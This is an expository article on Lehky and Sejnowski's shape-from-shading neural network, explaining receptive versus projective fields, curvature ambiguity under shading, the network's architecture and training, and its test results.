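# Projective fields and the shape-from-shading network: what a unit's outgoing connections say about its function

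## Receptive fields, edge detectors and trained networks

The projective field of a neuron is the pattern of its effects on the neurons that receive its signals. The term is modeled on "receptive field", the older and much better known term for the pattern of input that drives a neuron. Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski, two neuroscientists then at Johns Hopkins University, proposed the idea of a projective field in the late 1980s to make sense of a small artificial neural network they had trained to estimate the curvature of surfaces from shaded pictures.

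Most of the units in the trained network's middle layer responded best to bars and edges of light at particular angles. Many neurons in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys respond in the same way, and neuroscientists commonly took them for edge detectors, cells that signal the boundaries of objects. But the network's units were not detecting object boundaries, because the network had never received an image that contained one. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, explain that they kept sharp boundaries out of the training images so that shading was the only clue to shape.

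Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, concluded that a neuron's receptive field alone is a poor guide to its function, and that one must also look at its outgoing connections. They based this conclusion about brains on a simulation. It challenges the habit of inferring a neuron's function from its receptive field, which goes back to famous experiments in neuroscience.

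### Cells that respond to lines

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, defined a visual cell's receptive field as the region of the retina or visual field over which one can influence the cell's firing. In practice, the term also covers where in that region light excites the cell and where it inhibits it.

Receptive fields in the retina are round. Stephen Kuffler, in whose laboratory David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began their work together, found two types of cell carrying signals out of the cat's eye. An on-centre cell fires more when light falls on a small disc and less when light falls on the ring around it. An off-centre cell does the reverse. Light spread evenly over the whole field excites and inhibits the cell at once, so it has less effect than a spot that just fills the centre. In his Nobel lecture,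 *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) pointed out that a centre-surround cell's response to a scene therefore hardly changes when the sun goes behind a cloud, and neither does our sense of which objects are black and which are white.

The signals pass from the retina to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain whose cells have the same round fields, and then to the primary visual cortex. Nobody knew what the cortex did with them. In 1958 Hubel and Wiesel spent about a month testing cortical cells in anaesthetised cats with spots of light and learned little. Then they recorded from one cell for nine hours. They made no progress for the first three or four hours, and after that they got only vague responses. The cell suddenly fired in a long burst as they were pushing in a glass slide with a black dot on it. It was responding to the faint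 straight shadow that the edge of the slide cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when that line was within a narrow range of orientations.

In their 1962 paper, Hubel and Wiesel sorted 303 cells from forty cats into two classes. In the 233 simple cells, excitatory and inhibitory zones lay side by side, with straight parallel boundaries. A common arrangement was a long narrow excitatory strip with an inhibitory flank on each side, and a slit of light that just filled the strip produced the strongest response. Turning the slit by more than five or ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. They could use a map of the zones to predict, at least roughly, how a cell would respond to any shape.

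Nobody could make such a prediction for the remaining 70 cells, the complex cells. Ringach (2004), in *Mapping receptive fields in primary visual cortex*, notes that Hubel and Wiesel defined this class by exclusion. A complex cell also needs a line at a particular orientation, but the line can lie anywhere in the receptive field. For most of these cells, nobody could mark out separate excitatory and inhibitory zones.

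Both simple and complex cells can be end-stopped, meaning that they respond less when a line grows beyond a certain length. Hubel estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of cells in the primary visual cortex are end-stopped. He and Wiesel first called them "hypercomplex" because they assumed these cells formed the next stage after the complex cells. Then the physiologist Bogdan Dreher found end-stopped cells that were otherwise simple, and Hubel came to prefer the names "simple end-stopped" and "complex end-stopped".

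To explain these fields, Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme. Several geniculate cells whose on-centres lie along a straight line on the retina would excite one simple cell, giving it a long excitatory strip. Many simple cells with the same orientation but slightly different positions would then excite one complex cell, so a line at the right orientation would drive it wherever the line fell within its receptive field. Hubel and Wiesel called the scheme tentative, but it became the standard picture. It explains a cell's responses by its incoming connections and leaves out where the cell sends its own signals.

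### How "responds to edges" became "detects edges"

In the 1962 paper, an "edge" is a stimulus consisting of two areas of different brightness separated by a straight line. A minority of the cells responded best to edges. Of the 116 simple cells whose zones Hubel and Wiesel mapped in detail, 17 had the two-zone layout for which an edge is the best stimulus. Of the 70 complex cells, 14 responded to edges and 50 to slits.

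Hubel and Wiesel presented their ideas about the cells' role in perception as speculation. They suggested, for example, that the borders of a shape excite a certain set of complex cells, and that these might all connect to some later cell, which would then respond to the shape wherever it appeared. This was a guess about outgoing connections, and they had no recordings to support it. They also warned about their method. They had to try one stimulus after another on each complex cell and describe the cell by whatever worked best, which could lead them to over- or underestimate the complexity of what the cell needs and so make their account of its function less precise.

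Much of that caution later disappeared. In *Open Questions About Computation in Cerebral Cortex*, Sejnowski (1987) recalls how surprising it was that the firing of single cortical cells matched simple features of a stimulus at all. This early success led to the idea that single neurons code simple features and perhaps simple percepts. Mollon (1977) opened *Neural Analysis*, a textbook chapter, with neurons "apparently designed to detect" features that help to identify objects, including the spatial change that may mark an object's contour. Ten years later, Sejnowski and Lehky wrote that oriented cells in the cortex were generally assumed to detect the boundaries of objects.

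The recordings do not establish this, because the reading depends on two further inferences. The first is that the stimulus that drove a cell best, among those the experimenters happened to try, shows the cell's function. The second is that an edge in the image is the edge of an object, although, as Sejnowski points out, a local edge may also come from the texture of a surface or the border of a shadow. Some researchers disagreed with the reading and held that the cells measure spatial frequency, which is how finely light and dark alternate across the image. But edge detection was the default interpretation, and the hierarchical picture behind it has lasted. *Wider Than the Sky*, a review from 2025, still describes that picture as the prevailing model and proposes a different one.

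### A network with a hidden layer

A common mathematical model of a simple cell, which Ringach reviews, has two steps. The first step multiplies the light at each point of the receptive field by a number, positive in the excitatory zones and negative in the inhibitory ones, and adds up the results. The second uses a curve to convert the total into a firing rate. Real simple cells differ from this model in several ways. For example, the activity of neighbouring cells raises or lowers their responses. But the model gets a good deal right, and a unit in an artificial neural network does nearly the same arithmetic.

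Unit *i* receives the activity *s*ⱼ of each unit *j* that connects to it, through a connection of strength *w*ᵢⱼ. That strength is the weight. A positive weight excites and a negative one inhibits. The unit's total input is the weighted sum

*E*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ

and an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, turns this total into the unit's own activity. The usual formula is

*s*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*E*ᵢ))

which stays near 0 when the total is very negative and approaches 1 when it is large. With inputs of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 2 and −3, for example, the total is 0.5 and the activity about 0.62. Each unit also has a bias, a constant that joins the sum and works like a threshold with its sign reversed.

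Lehky and Sejnowski's network had three layers. They decided in advance that the input units would respond to light in centre-surround fields like those of the retina, and that the output units would represent the curvature of the surface and its direction. They did not specify what the 27 hidden units in the middle layer should respond to. Training set the weights of the hidden units' incoming and outgoing connections.

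The training method was back-propagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had published in 1986. The weights start at small random values. The network receives an image and computes an output, and the procedure measures the error as the sum of the squared differences between that output and the correct one. Calculus gives, for every weight, the direction of change that would reduce the error, and the procedure moves the weight a small step that way:

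Δ*w*ᵢⱼ = ε δᵢ *s*ⱼ

Here ε sets the size of the step, and δᵢ measures how strongly, and in which direction, a change in unit *i*'s total input would reduce the error. For an output unit, δ comes from the unit's own error. A hidden unit has no correct output of its own, so the procedure multiplies the δ of each output unit it connects to by the weight of that connection and adds up the results. In both cases, the slope of the sigmoid scales δ. The error travels backwards through the network, which gives the procedure its name. A hidden unit's incoming weights therefore change according to the effect its activity has through its outgoing weights, so what the unit comes to respond to depends on where its signals go from the first step of training.

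### The projective field

Sejnowski and Lehky drew each hidden unit as a grey panel covered in small squares. White squares show excitatory weights, black squares show inhibitory ones, and the area of each square shows the weight's strength. Two hexagons of squares at the bottom show the weights from the on-centre and off-centre input units, and a rectangular grid at the top shows the weights to the output units.

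The hexagons correspond loosely to the unit's receptive field, since light that falls where the on-centre hexagon has white squares tends to excite the unit. White means excitation rather than light, so a white square in the off-centre hexagon marks a place where a dark spot excites the unit.

The grid at the top of the panel is the unit's projective field. The 1987 text introduces the term almost in passing, with the words "This might be called", as an analogy with the receptive field, and cites no earlier user. In Lehky and Sejnowski's 1988 version, it means the connections a neuron makes with neurons at later stages of processing. For a hidden unit, the projective field is its list of outgoing weights. A living neuron has no such list, and its influence may pass through several further stages, so it is safer to describe its projective field as the pattern of its effects on later cells.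 A physiologist recording with an electrode can work out something like the bottom of the panel, but has nothing that corresponds to the top. Sejnowski and Lehky held that the top was needed to identify a hidden unit's function, meaning what it contributes to the computation, as distinct from what makes it respond.

The work came out in three versions. The first, in 1987, was a chapter for a short course on computational neuroscience at the Society for Neuroscience. The chapter also described a model of binocular rivalry, the alternation in what one sees when the two eyes receive incompatible images. On 2 June 1988, *Nature* published a three-page version by Lehky and Sejnowski, whose subtitle stated the thesis that "neural function arises from both receptive and projective fields". The full paper followed in 1990 in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society*. It was communicated to the society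 by Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had by then turned to studying the brain. He had already been thanked in the 1987 chapter for many discussions about vision.

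## Recovering surface curvature from shading

A shaded image alone does not determine a surface's curvature, because differently curved surfaces can produce the same image under different lights. The network could learn a single answer for each image only because Lehky and Sejnowski built two assumptions about the world into the training images.

### Principal curvatures

A straight line has zero curvature, and a circle of radius *r* has curvature 1/*r*, so smaller circles curve more sharply. A plane that contains the surface normal at a point, the direction perpendicular to the surface there, cuts the surface along a curve. The curvature of that curve at the point is the surface's curvature in that direction, and it usually changes as the plane turns around the normal. A ball has the same curvature in every direction, while a pipe with a radius of 5 centimetres has a curvature of 0 along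 its length and 0.2 per centimetre around it.

The largest and smallest of these values are the principal curvatures, k₁ and k₂, and their directions are always perpendicular. Together they determine the curvature in every other direction. At an angle θ from the direction of k₁, the curvature is k₁cos²θ + k₂sin²θ.

The signs of the two principal curvatures determine the kind of shape. If positive curvature means bulging towards the viewer, the surface is convex when both are positive, like the outside of an egg, and concave when both are negative, like the inside of a bowl. If the signs differ, the surface is a saddle, which rises in one direction and falls in the other, like a mountain pass.

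Much of the earlier work in computer vision tried to find the surface normal at each point, but a normal changes whenever the object or the viewer turns. Sejnowski and Lehky saw an advantage in using the principal curvatures, which do not depend on the coordinate system. Later findings about human vision also suggest an advantage for curvature. According to Koenderink, van Doorn and Pont (2012), in *Shading, a View from the Inside*, people looking at the same picture disagree a good deal about its depth, but they do so systematically, so that tilting one person's whole surface and stretching it in depth gives another's. Two such people may disagree about every normal, but if the surface is shallow, they will roughly agree on the signs of the two curvatures and the ratio between them.

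### Four surfaces for one image

The simplest theory of shading concerns matte surfaces, which scatter light equally in all directions. The brightness of a matte surface is proportional to the cosine of the angle between its normal and the direction of the light. Koenderink and colleagues point out that applying this rule to a whole scene also requires the surface to be smooth, opaque and uniform, the light to be far away and visible from every part of the surface, and light reflected from one part of the surface to another to be negligible.

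Even then, the brightness at one point says little. The orientation of a surface takes two numbers to describe, the slope *p* from left to right and the slope *q* from bottom to top. Ikeuchi and Horn (1981), in *Numerical Shape from Shading and Occluding Boundaries*, wrote the relation between orientation and brightness as

R(p, q) = E(x, y)

where E is the brightness at a point in the image and R, the reflectance map, gives the brightness of a surface with slopes *p* and *q* under the light in question. This is one equation with two unknowns. Its solutions are all the normals that make the right angle with the light, and they form a cone around the light's direction. One way out is to measure something else as well. *A Theory of Shape Reconstruction from Heat Conduction and Shading* (2026) adds a cue from the flow of heat, which on its own leaves a choice between convex and concave at each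 point. With a known light, the two cues together give a single normal almost everywhere.

The other way out is to look at a whole patch and assume that its surface has a simple form. Take a surface whose highest or lowest point is at the centre of the image, with the *x* and *y* axes along its principal directions and the *z* axis pointing at the viewer:

z = −(k₁x² + k₂y²)/2

At the centre its principal curvatures are exactly k₁ and k₂. Its slopes at any point are −k₁x and −k₂y, so the normal points along (k₁x, k₂y, 1). Let (Lx, Ly, Lz) be an arrow of length 1 pointing towards the light. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is then

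brightness = (Lx·k₁x + Ly·k₂y + Lz) / √(1 + k₁²x² + k₂²y²)

In the denominator, the curvatures appear only as squares, so their signs make no difference. In the numerator, k₁ appears only multiplied by Lx, and k₂ only multiplied by Ly. Reversing the signs of k₁ and Lx together therefore leaves the brightness of every point unchanged, and so does reversing the signs of k₂ and Ly together. Making neither change, either one, or both gives four surfaces that can produce the same image.

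Here is an example with curvatures of 2 and 1. The tilt is the direction of the light as seen in the image, measured anticlockwise from the *x* axis.

| Surface | k₁, k₂ | Light (Lx, Ly, Lz) | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump | 2, 1 | 2/3, 1/3, 2/3 | 27° |
| Dent | −2, −1 | −2/3, −1/3, 2/3 | 207° |
| Saddle | 2, −1 | 2/3, −1/3, 2/3 | −27° |
| Saddle | −2, 1 | −2/3, 1/3, 2/3 | 153° |

At the point x = 0.5, y = 0.5, the numerator is 2/3 + 1/6 + 2/3 = 1.5 for all four surfaces, and the denominator is √2.25 = 1.5. The brightness is 1, the maximum, because each surface directly faces its own light there. At x = −0.5, y = 0.5, all four have a brightness of about 0.11.

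A bump lit from the right and a dent lit from the left are both bright on the right. This familiar swap between bump and dent requires the light to turn by 180°. Moving the light from 27° to −27° reverses only Ly, and the matching surface is then a saddle.

In 1866, Ernst Mach wrote down an equation for the brightness of surfaces and saw that many curved surfaces could fit the same pattern of light. Xiong, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2013), in *From Shading to Local Shape*, proved that if a surface patch is exactly quadratic, as the patches here are, at most four surfaces can produce a given image. The proof allows the patch to be tilted and the strength of the light to be unknown, and a grid of 5 by 5 pixels supplies enough measurements. Kunsberg and Zucker (2013), in *Characterizing Ambiguity in Light Source Invariant Shape from Shading*, reached a consistent result from the directions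 of the lines of equal brightness.

Some special shapes are more ambiguous. If one curvature is zero, as on a cylinder, each of the four surfaces can produce the same image under a range of lights. If the two curvatures are equal in size, infinitely many surfaces are possible. For instance, the image of a round bump could also come from a saddle turned to any angle, if the light moves to match.

Conversely, Xiong and colleagues showed that knowing the light usually leaves only one possible surface. This fails when the light comes from the viewer's direction or when its tilt lines up with a principal direction. With the light directly behind the viewer, Lx and Ly are both zero, so reversing them changes nothing and all four surfaces look the same under that light.

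### Light from above, and no saddles

Lehky and Sejnowski assumed that the light always came from above and that the two principal curvatures always had the same sign. They made these assumptions instead of giving the network the location of the light.

Both assumptions are needed. In the example, with the *y* axis pointing up, the lights at 27° and 153° are above the surface and the other two are below it, so assuming light from above leaves the bump and one of the saddles. Assuming curvatures of the same sign leaves the bump and the dent, so only the bump satisfies both assumptions. Together, the assumptions also resolve the case of the round bump and its infinitely many saddles. They cannot distinguish a bump from a dent when the light comes from directly behind the viewer or exactly from the side, because both shapes then fit equally well.

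Sejnowski and Lehky could defend the first assumption by pointing to evidence that people also see shapes as if light came from above. They offered no such evidence for the second, which is harder to accept because saddles are common on real objects. Examples include the skin between the thumb and forefinger and the side of the neck where it widens into the shoulder. A network trained on these images cannot recognise saddles. The picture of the saddle lit from 153° is identical to that of the bump lit from 27°, so the network has to give the same answer for both.

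They suggested that the second assumption might become unnecessary if the model had to describe a larger, more complicated surface consistently. Their network processed each patch in isolation, which they compared to looking at the world through a long narrow tube. Several such networks side by side might use a patch's surroundings to resolve ambiguities in the patch itself, but the researchers did not build such an array.

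People may do something similar to the network. Koenderink and colleagues observe that viewers of simple shaded pictures report a rounded bump or dent, although saddles and other shapes would fit just as well. They call this "quite an extreme move". But they suspect that other cues in the pictures lead viewers to these answers, so the reports are weak evidence that people rule out saddles when shading is the only cue.

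### The training images

The training set contained 2,000 computer-generated images of matte surfaces. Each surface was an elliptic paraboloid, the bowl-shaped surface in the formula above with both curvatures of the same sign, and it faced the viewer, so its axis lay along the line of sight. Seven numbers determined an image: the two principal curvatures, the direction of the larger one, the horizontal and vertical position of the surface's centre, and two angles for the direction of the light. To move the centre to (x₀, y₀) and turn the surface through an angle α, one replaces *x* and *y* in the formula for the surface with

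u = (x − x₀)cos α + (y − y₀)sin α

v = −(x − x₀)sin α + (y − y₀)cos α

The network's output was supposed to depend only on the first three numbers, not on the other four. This is difficult because moving the light can make the bright side of a bump dark without changing the bump.

Using a paraboloid also kept object boundaries out of the images. A paraboloid facing the viewer has a finite slope everywhere, so its surface never curves out of sight as a ball's does, and if it fills the picture, no outline appears.

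Shadows could have reintroduced edges. In the example, the formula gives about −0.11 at x = −0.5, y = −0.5. The negative value means the bump faces away from the light at that point, which in reality would be black. The gradual shading would stop where the black region begins, and a network might learn to use that boundary. In their 1990 version, Lehky and Sejnowski avoided this by making the light partly diffuse, with a minimum reflectance of 0.05.

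A shifted circle gives a smooth rule of this kind. If one plots the ordinary matte rule as a distance from a central point, with a separate distance for each angle θ between the normal and the light, the result is a circle that passes through the central point. At 90 degrees the distance is zero. Shifting the circle a little so that the point lies just inside it gives

R(θ) = d·cos θ + √(r² − d²sin²θ)

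where *r* is the radius of the circle and *d* is the distance from the point to the circle's centre. With r = 0.525 and d = 0.475, the reflectance is 1 for a surface facing the light, about 0.22 at 90 degrees and 0.05 for a surface facing directly away. This does not remove the fourfold ambiguity. The reflectance still depends only on the angle θ, and that angle is the same at every point for all four surfaces.

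The images were also easier than real ones because every surface was exactly quadratic. On other surfaces, curvature can change less regularly from place to place. Kunsberg and Zucker show that how shading varies across a patch then depends on those changes as well as on the curvature. Xiong and colleagues found that when brightness measurements contain noise, very different surfaces can fit them almost equally well, even with a known light, so they recommended keeping a set of likely shapes for each patch. Good results on noise-free images of paraboloids therefore do not show how well the same method would work on a photograph.

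### Methods that solved the equations

When Lehky and Sejnowski trained their network, computer scientists already had methods for recovering shape from shading. These methods worked backwards from the equations of light and needed other information to supply what the image lacked.

Ikeuchi and Horn assumed that the reflectance map was known, which in practice means knowing both the material and the lighting. They got the rest from the object's outline. Where a smooth object curves out of sight, the line of sight just grazes its surface, so the normal there is at right angles to the line of sight. In the image, it is also at right angles to the outline. That fixes the orientation completely all along the edge, and the method works inwards from there. It looks for the surface that minimises

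∬ [ fₓ² + f_y² + gₓ² + g_y² + λ(E − R)² ] dx dy

Here *f* and *g* describe the surface's orientation. Ikeuchi and Horn used them instead of the slopes *p* and *q*, which become infinite at the outline. The first four terms measure how quickly the orientation changes from point to point, so they favour smooth surfaces. The last term measures the error between the predicted brightness R and the actual brightness E, weighted by λ. The computer improves its estimate step by step until it settles. Ikeuchi and Horn found the method effective in numerical experiments and applied it to pictures from a scanning electron microscope. Lehky and Sejnowski's images had no outline for the method to use.

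In *Local Shading Analysis*, Pentland (1984) used the brightness at a single point and its first and second derivatives, which describe how the brightness changes around that point. He did not need an outline or a known light. He proved that if the two principal curvatures are equal, these numbers always match exactly one combination of orientation, curvature, overhead light and overall brightness. He too assumed light from above, and his assumption about the curvatures was stricter than Lehky and Sejnowski's. His method is exact for a ball but cannot measure how elongated an egg is. Pentland then used the surrounding region to estimate whether a surface was flat, curved in one direction or curved in both, and whether a region was convex, concave or a saddle.

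His colleague at SRI International, Smith (1983), was less optimistic about local methods. In *Shape From Shading*, Smith argued that the shading around a point determines at most the ratio between the curvatures in two perpendicular image directions, not their sizes. Xiong and colleagues could recover more from a patch because they assumed that the surface was exactly quadratic across it.

Sejnowski and Lehky set the analytical approach aside because they thought it relied on biologically implausible assumptions and was hard to reconcile with the nervous system. This objection is fair, since the method requires the lighting to be known in advance. But their own approach had assumptions too, built into the choice of training images, where the light always came from above and no surface was ever a saddle. Training also required the correct curvatures for all 2,000 images, which they had because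 they had made the surfaces themselves.

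## How the network was built, trained and tested

The network that learned from these images had 122 input units, 27 hidden units and 24 output units. Signals ran only from input to output, and each hidden unit received a connection from every input unit and sent one to every output unit. The hidden units therefore had 3,294 incoming weights and 648 outgoing ones, a total of 3,942, not counting biases.

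Sejnowski and Lehky called their way of working, in which they fixed the two outer layers and left the middle one to training, "outside-in".

### The input layer

The input units were 61 on-centre and 61 off-centre units. Each set formed a hexagonal grid, with one unit in the middle and rings of 6, 12, 18 and 24 around it. The two grids lay on top of each other, so one unit of each kind sampled every grid point. Neighbouring receptive fields overlapped a good deal.

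Each field had the shape of a filter called the Laplacian of a Gaussian, which comes from adding up a bell curve's second derivatives in two perpendicular directions. For an on-centre unit, leaving aside the overall scale, the formula is

w(r) = (1 − r²/2σ²) e^(−r²/2σ²)

where *r* is the distance from the middle of the field and σ sets the field's width. The value is 1 in the middle, falls to zero at about 1.4σ, reaches its lowest point of about −0.14 at 2σ and then fades away. An off-centre unit has the same field with the signs reversed. To get a unit's response, one multiplies the brightness at each point by the value of the filter there and adds up the results.

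The positive and negative parts of the filter cancel exactly, so uniform light produces no response. A steady ramp from dark to light produces none either, because the extra light on one side makes up for the missing light on the other. The unit responds where the slope of the brightness changes, so it roughly measures the second derivative of the image.

Sejnowski and Lehky noted that filters of this kind tend to compensate for changes in the direction of the light. The brightness formula for a matte paraboloid shows why. Near the centre of the surface, the response of a small on-centre field is roughly proportional to

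Lz(k₁² + k₂²) + Lx·k₁(3k₁² + k₂²)x + Ly·k₂(k₁² + 3k₂²)y

At the centre, *x* and *y* are zero and only the first term remains, so it makes no difference whether the light is to the left or the right. For example, if the light on a bump with curvatures of 2 and 1 moves from (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) to (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3), the brightness at x = 0.5, y = 0 drops from 0.94 to 0, but the response at the centre stays the same.

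The first term contains only the squares of the curvatures, so it is also the same for a bump and a dent. The two differ in the other terms. If the principal directions are horizontal and vertical and the light is above, the last term makes on-centre responses stronger above the centre of a bump and weaker below it, and does the opposite for a dent. Comparing the responses of higher and lower input units can therefore reveal the sign of the curvature.

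This comparison fails, and sign errors are unavoidable, when light comes from directly behind the viewer or exactly from the side, the two cases where a bump and a dent can look identical. When the light is close to one of those directions, the difference is small, and a small error elsewhere in the calculation can outweigh it.

The input filters thus did part of the processing before any learned weights were applied. Sejnowski, Koch and Churchland (1988) wrote in *Computational Neuroscience* that a layered network's performance on a particular problem depends critically on how its input units represent incoming information.

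### The output code

The 24 output units formed a grid of four rows and six columns. The columns corresponded to six orientations of the larger principal curvature, 30° apart from 0° to 150°. These six spanned the full range because a line rotated by 180° has the same orientation. The top two rows represented the smaller curvature, one for positive (convex) values and the other for negative (concave) values. The bottom two rows did the same for the larger curvature.

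Each output unit responded most strongly to one combination of curvature and orientation, and less strongly the further a surface was from that combination. A single unit's activity is therefore ambiguous. An intermediate response could come from a surface with the preferred curvature but a slightly different orientation, from one with the preferred orientation but a larger or smaller curvature, or from infinitely many other combinations.

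The solution is a distributed representation, in which several broadly tuned units represent a value together. Sejnowski and Lehky compared it to colour vision. The eye has three types of colour receptor, each responding to a wide range of wavelengths. The response of one type gives little information about a colour, but the relative responses of all three distinguish a very large number of colours. The advantage is that a few broadly tuned units can do the work of many narrowly tuned ones.

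In the first example in Lehky and Sejnowski's 1990 paper, the surface has curvatures of 4.2 and 10.8 per degree and an orientation of 37.8°. The radius of curvature is measured as an angle in the visual field, so 10.8 per degree means a radius of about 0.09°. In the 30° column, the network had to produce an activity of about 0.39 for the smaller curvature and 0.77 for the larger.

Both curvature units prefer a value of 8 on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios count as equal distances. The value 10.8 is 1.35 times the preferred one, while 4.2 is smaller than it by a factor of 1.9, so the larger curvature gets the stronger response. A convenient formula, with the widths of its two bell curves chosen to match the two target values, is

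target = e^(−Δ²/800) × e^(−(log₂(k/8))²)

where Δ is the number of degrees between the surface's orientation and the one the unit prefers, and *k* is the curvature. In the 30° column Δ is 7.8, and the first factor is 0.93. The second factor is 0.42 for a curvature of 4.2 and 0.83 for 10.8. Multiplying gives 0.39 and 0.77. The same formula fills in the rest of the grid:

| Row | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° |
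|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller curvature, convex | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Smaller curvature, concave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger curvature, convex | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Larger curvature, concave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The orientation is easy to recover from the ratio between the 30° and 60° columns. This ratio is the same in both convex rows because curvature affects a whole row equally. It shows that the orientation is between 30° and 60°, nearer to 30°.

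The size of a curvature is harder to recover, because a single preferred value, 8, covers all the positive values and another, −8, covers all the negative ones. Two curvatures on opposite sides of the peak can produce the same response. With the formula above, 10.8 gives the same response as 5.9, and 4.2 the same as 15.2. Here the second ambiguity can be resolved, because the smaller curvature cannot be 15.2 if the larger one is at most 10.8. But the output does not show whether the larger curvature is 10.8 or 5.9.

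Sejnowski and Lehky acknowledged that their network represented curvature poorly. They said this could be improved by adding output units with overlapping curvature preferences, or by filtering the image with centre-surround fields of several sizes. Both would have taken a lot of computing time, and in 1987 they had done neither. So the output layer represented the surface's orientation well, and whether it was convex or concave, but not the principal curvatures they had set out to measure.

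### Training

The network received the 2,000 images one at a time. According to the 1987 chapter, the back-propagation procedure adjusted the weights using a running average of the changes calculated from each image. The earlier average typically counted for 90 per cent of the new one, so one unusual image could not change the weights much. The procedure also typically ignored any output unit whose activity was within 0.1 of the correct value, so the network did not keep training on outputs that were already close enough.

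Performance levelled off after about 40,000 presentations, or 20 passes through the whole set. By then the median correlation between the network's output and the correct output was about 0.88. Sejnowski and Lehky repeated the training many times from different random initial weights, and the best average correlation was always about 0.9.

### What a correlation of 0.88 means

For each image, the correlation compares the 24 activities the network produced with the 24 it should have produced. It is 1 when the two patterns match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. A value of 0.88 means the network usually activated the right units in roughly the right proportions. With 24 output units, that would be very unlikely by chance.

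The correlation does not show how far the network was off in degrees of orientation or in units of curvature. It is also unaffected by overall scale. If every output in the table above were half as large, the correlation would still be exactly 1, but curvatures calculated directly from the activities would be different.

The same table shows how different errors affect the correlation between a network's output and the correct output. For this surface, a network that got the orientation and the signs right but always treated the two curvatures as equal in size would still have a correlation of 0.94. If the curvatures were right but the orientation was 12° off, the correlation would be about 0.88. If the only error was that convex and concave were swapped, it would be about −0.2. These values depend on the exact shape of the tuning curves, but whatever that shape, sign errors lower the correlation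 far more than errors in the size of the curvatures.

The median also doesn't show how far below 0.88 the worse half of the images scored. A network that confused bumps with dents in one image out of ten could still have a high median. Such failures would tend to occur when the light came from nearly behind the viewer or nearly from the side.

### Fewer hidden units, or none

Sejnowski and Lehky found that about 20 of the network's 27 hidden units were enough for the best performance. The remaining units never developed any pattern of connections, and removing them did not change the result. The researchers called this "cell death". Since extra hidden units did not raise the correlation above 0.9, something other than a shortage of units must have limited performance. Possible causes include images that are ambiguous in principle, the coarse sampling of the image by 61 pairs of filters, and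 the training procedure.

More surprisingly, a network without hidden units also did fairly well in the 1990 paper. Its input units connect directly to its output units, so each output is a weighted sum of the 122 inputs, passed through the sigmoid.

The score of a network without hidden units measures how much of a task simple weighted sums can do. Terrence Sejnowski had also compared results with and without hidden units in NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained it on the 1,000 most common English words. Without hidden units, it chose the right speech sound 82 per cent of the time. With 120 hidden units, which could detect combinations of letters, it reached 98 per cent. Sejnowski and Rosenberg took the 82 per cent to be the part of the task that requires only linear separation, meaning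 that one weighted sum and a threshold can separate inputs that call for a response from those that do not.

By the same reasoning, much of the shape-from-shading task was easier than it sounds. Recovering curvature under an unknown light is hard in general, but Lehky and Sejnowski simplified the problem by excluding saddles and light from below. The centre-surround filters then removed part of the effect of the lighting. For some surfaces, a weighted sum can even distinguish a bump from a dent, by subtracting the on-centre responses lower in the image from those higher up.

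Churchland and Sejnowski (1990) wrote in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* that the network's intermediate units "are needed to perform the transformation". This is too strong, because a network without these hidden units performed fairly well. The hidden units were needed to raise performance from that level to the network's best. If a task can be solved in only one way, finding the same solution in a network and in the cortex is good evidence that the cortex performs that task. The evidence is weaker if a much simpler network can also do the task fairly well.

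### New images

Lehky and Sejnowski tested their network on images held back from training, because a network with nearly 4,000 adjustable weights might memorise its training images. The correlation was 0.91 for the training images and 0.88 for the new ones. The small difference shows that the network had learned something general about shaded paraboloids.

NETtalk performed less well on new material. After training on its 1,000 words, it averaged 77 per cent on a dictionary of 20,012 words. The two networks' scores are not directly comparable, but a difference is to be expected. English spelling has many exceptions that cannot be learned from other words, whereas every image in the shading task came from a single formula with seven adjustable numbers, so a new image always lay between training images.

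The 1990 paper also includes harder tests, with images that broke one of the rules the training images followed. The network was not trained further for these tests.

| Test images | Correlation |
|---|---|
| New paraboloids of the same kind | 0.88 |
| Images with shadow edges | 0.78 |
| Surfaces with highlights | 0.70 |
| Surfaces with halved reflectance | 0.59 |
| Ellipsoids | 0.58 |
| Surfaces with texture | 0.37 |

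Shadow edges did the least harm. The network had learned from images without sharp boundaries, but it still gave reasonable answers when boundaries appeared. Highlights, the bright spots where shiny objects reflect the light source, did somewhat more damage. Their position depends on where the viewer is, which the matte rule leaves out.

The result for reflectance shows a weakness in the input layer. If a whole surface reflects half as much light, every filter responds half as strongly. But in the training images, where the reflectance never changed, a weaker response meant a flatter surface or a light further to the side. The network could not separate these causes. A filter that responded to the ratio between the centre and the surround, as Hubel described for cells in the retina, would not have had this problem.

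Near the point closest to the viewer, an ellipsoid (an egg-like shape) is almost identical to a paraboloid, but further out it steepens until it curves out of sight. The drop to 0.58 therefore suggests that the network relied on the specific way shading changes across a paraboloid, as well as the curvature the two shapes share.

Texture reduced the network's performance the most. A filter that measures second derivatives responds strongly to small, rapid changes in brightness, and the markings on a textured surface produce many of these. All the input fields were also the same size, so the network could not use larger fields to average out the markings. Most real surfaces have some texture, and a correlation of 0.37 means the network would often fail on photographs of them.

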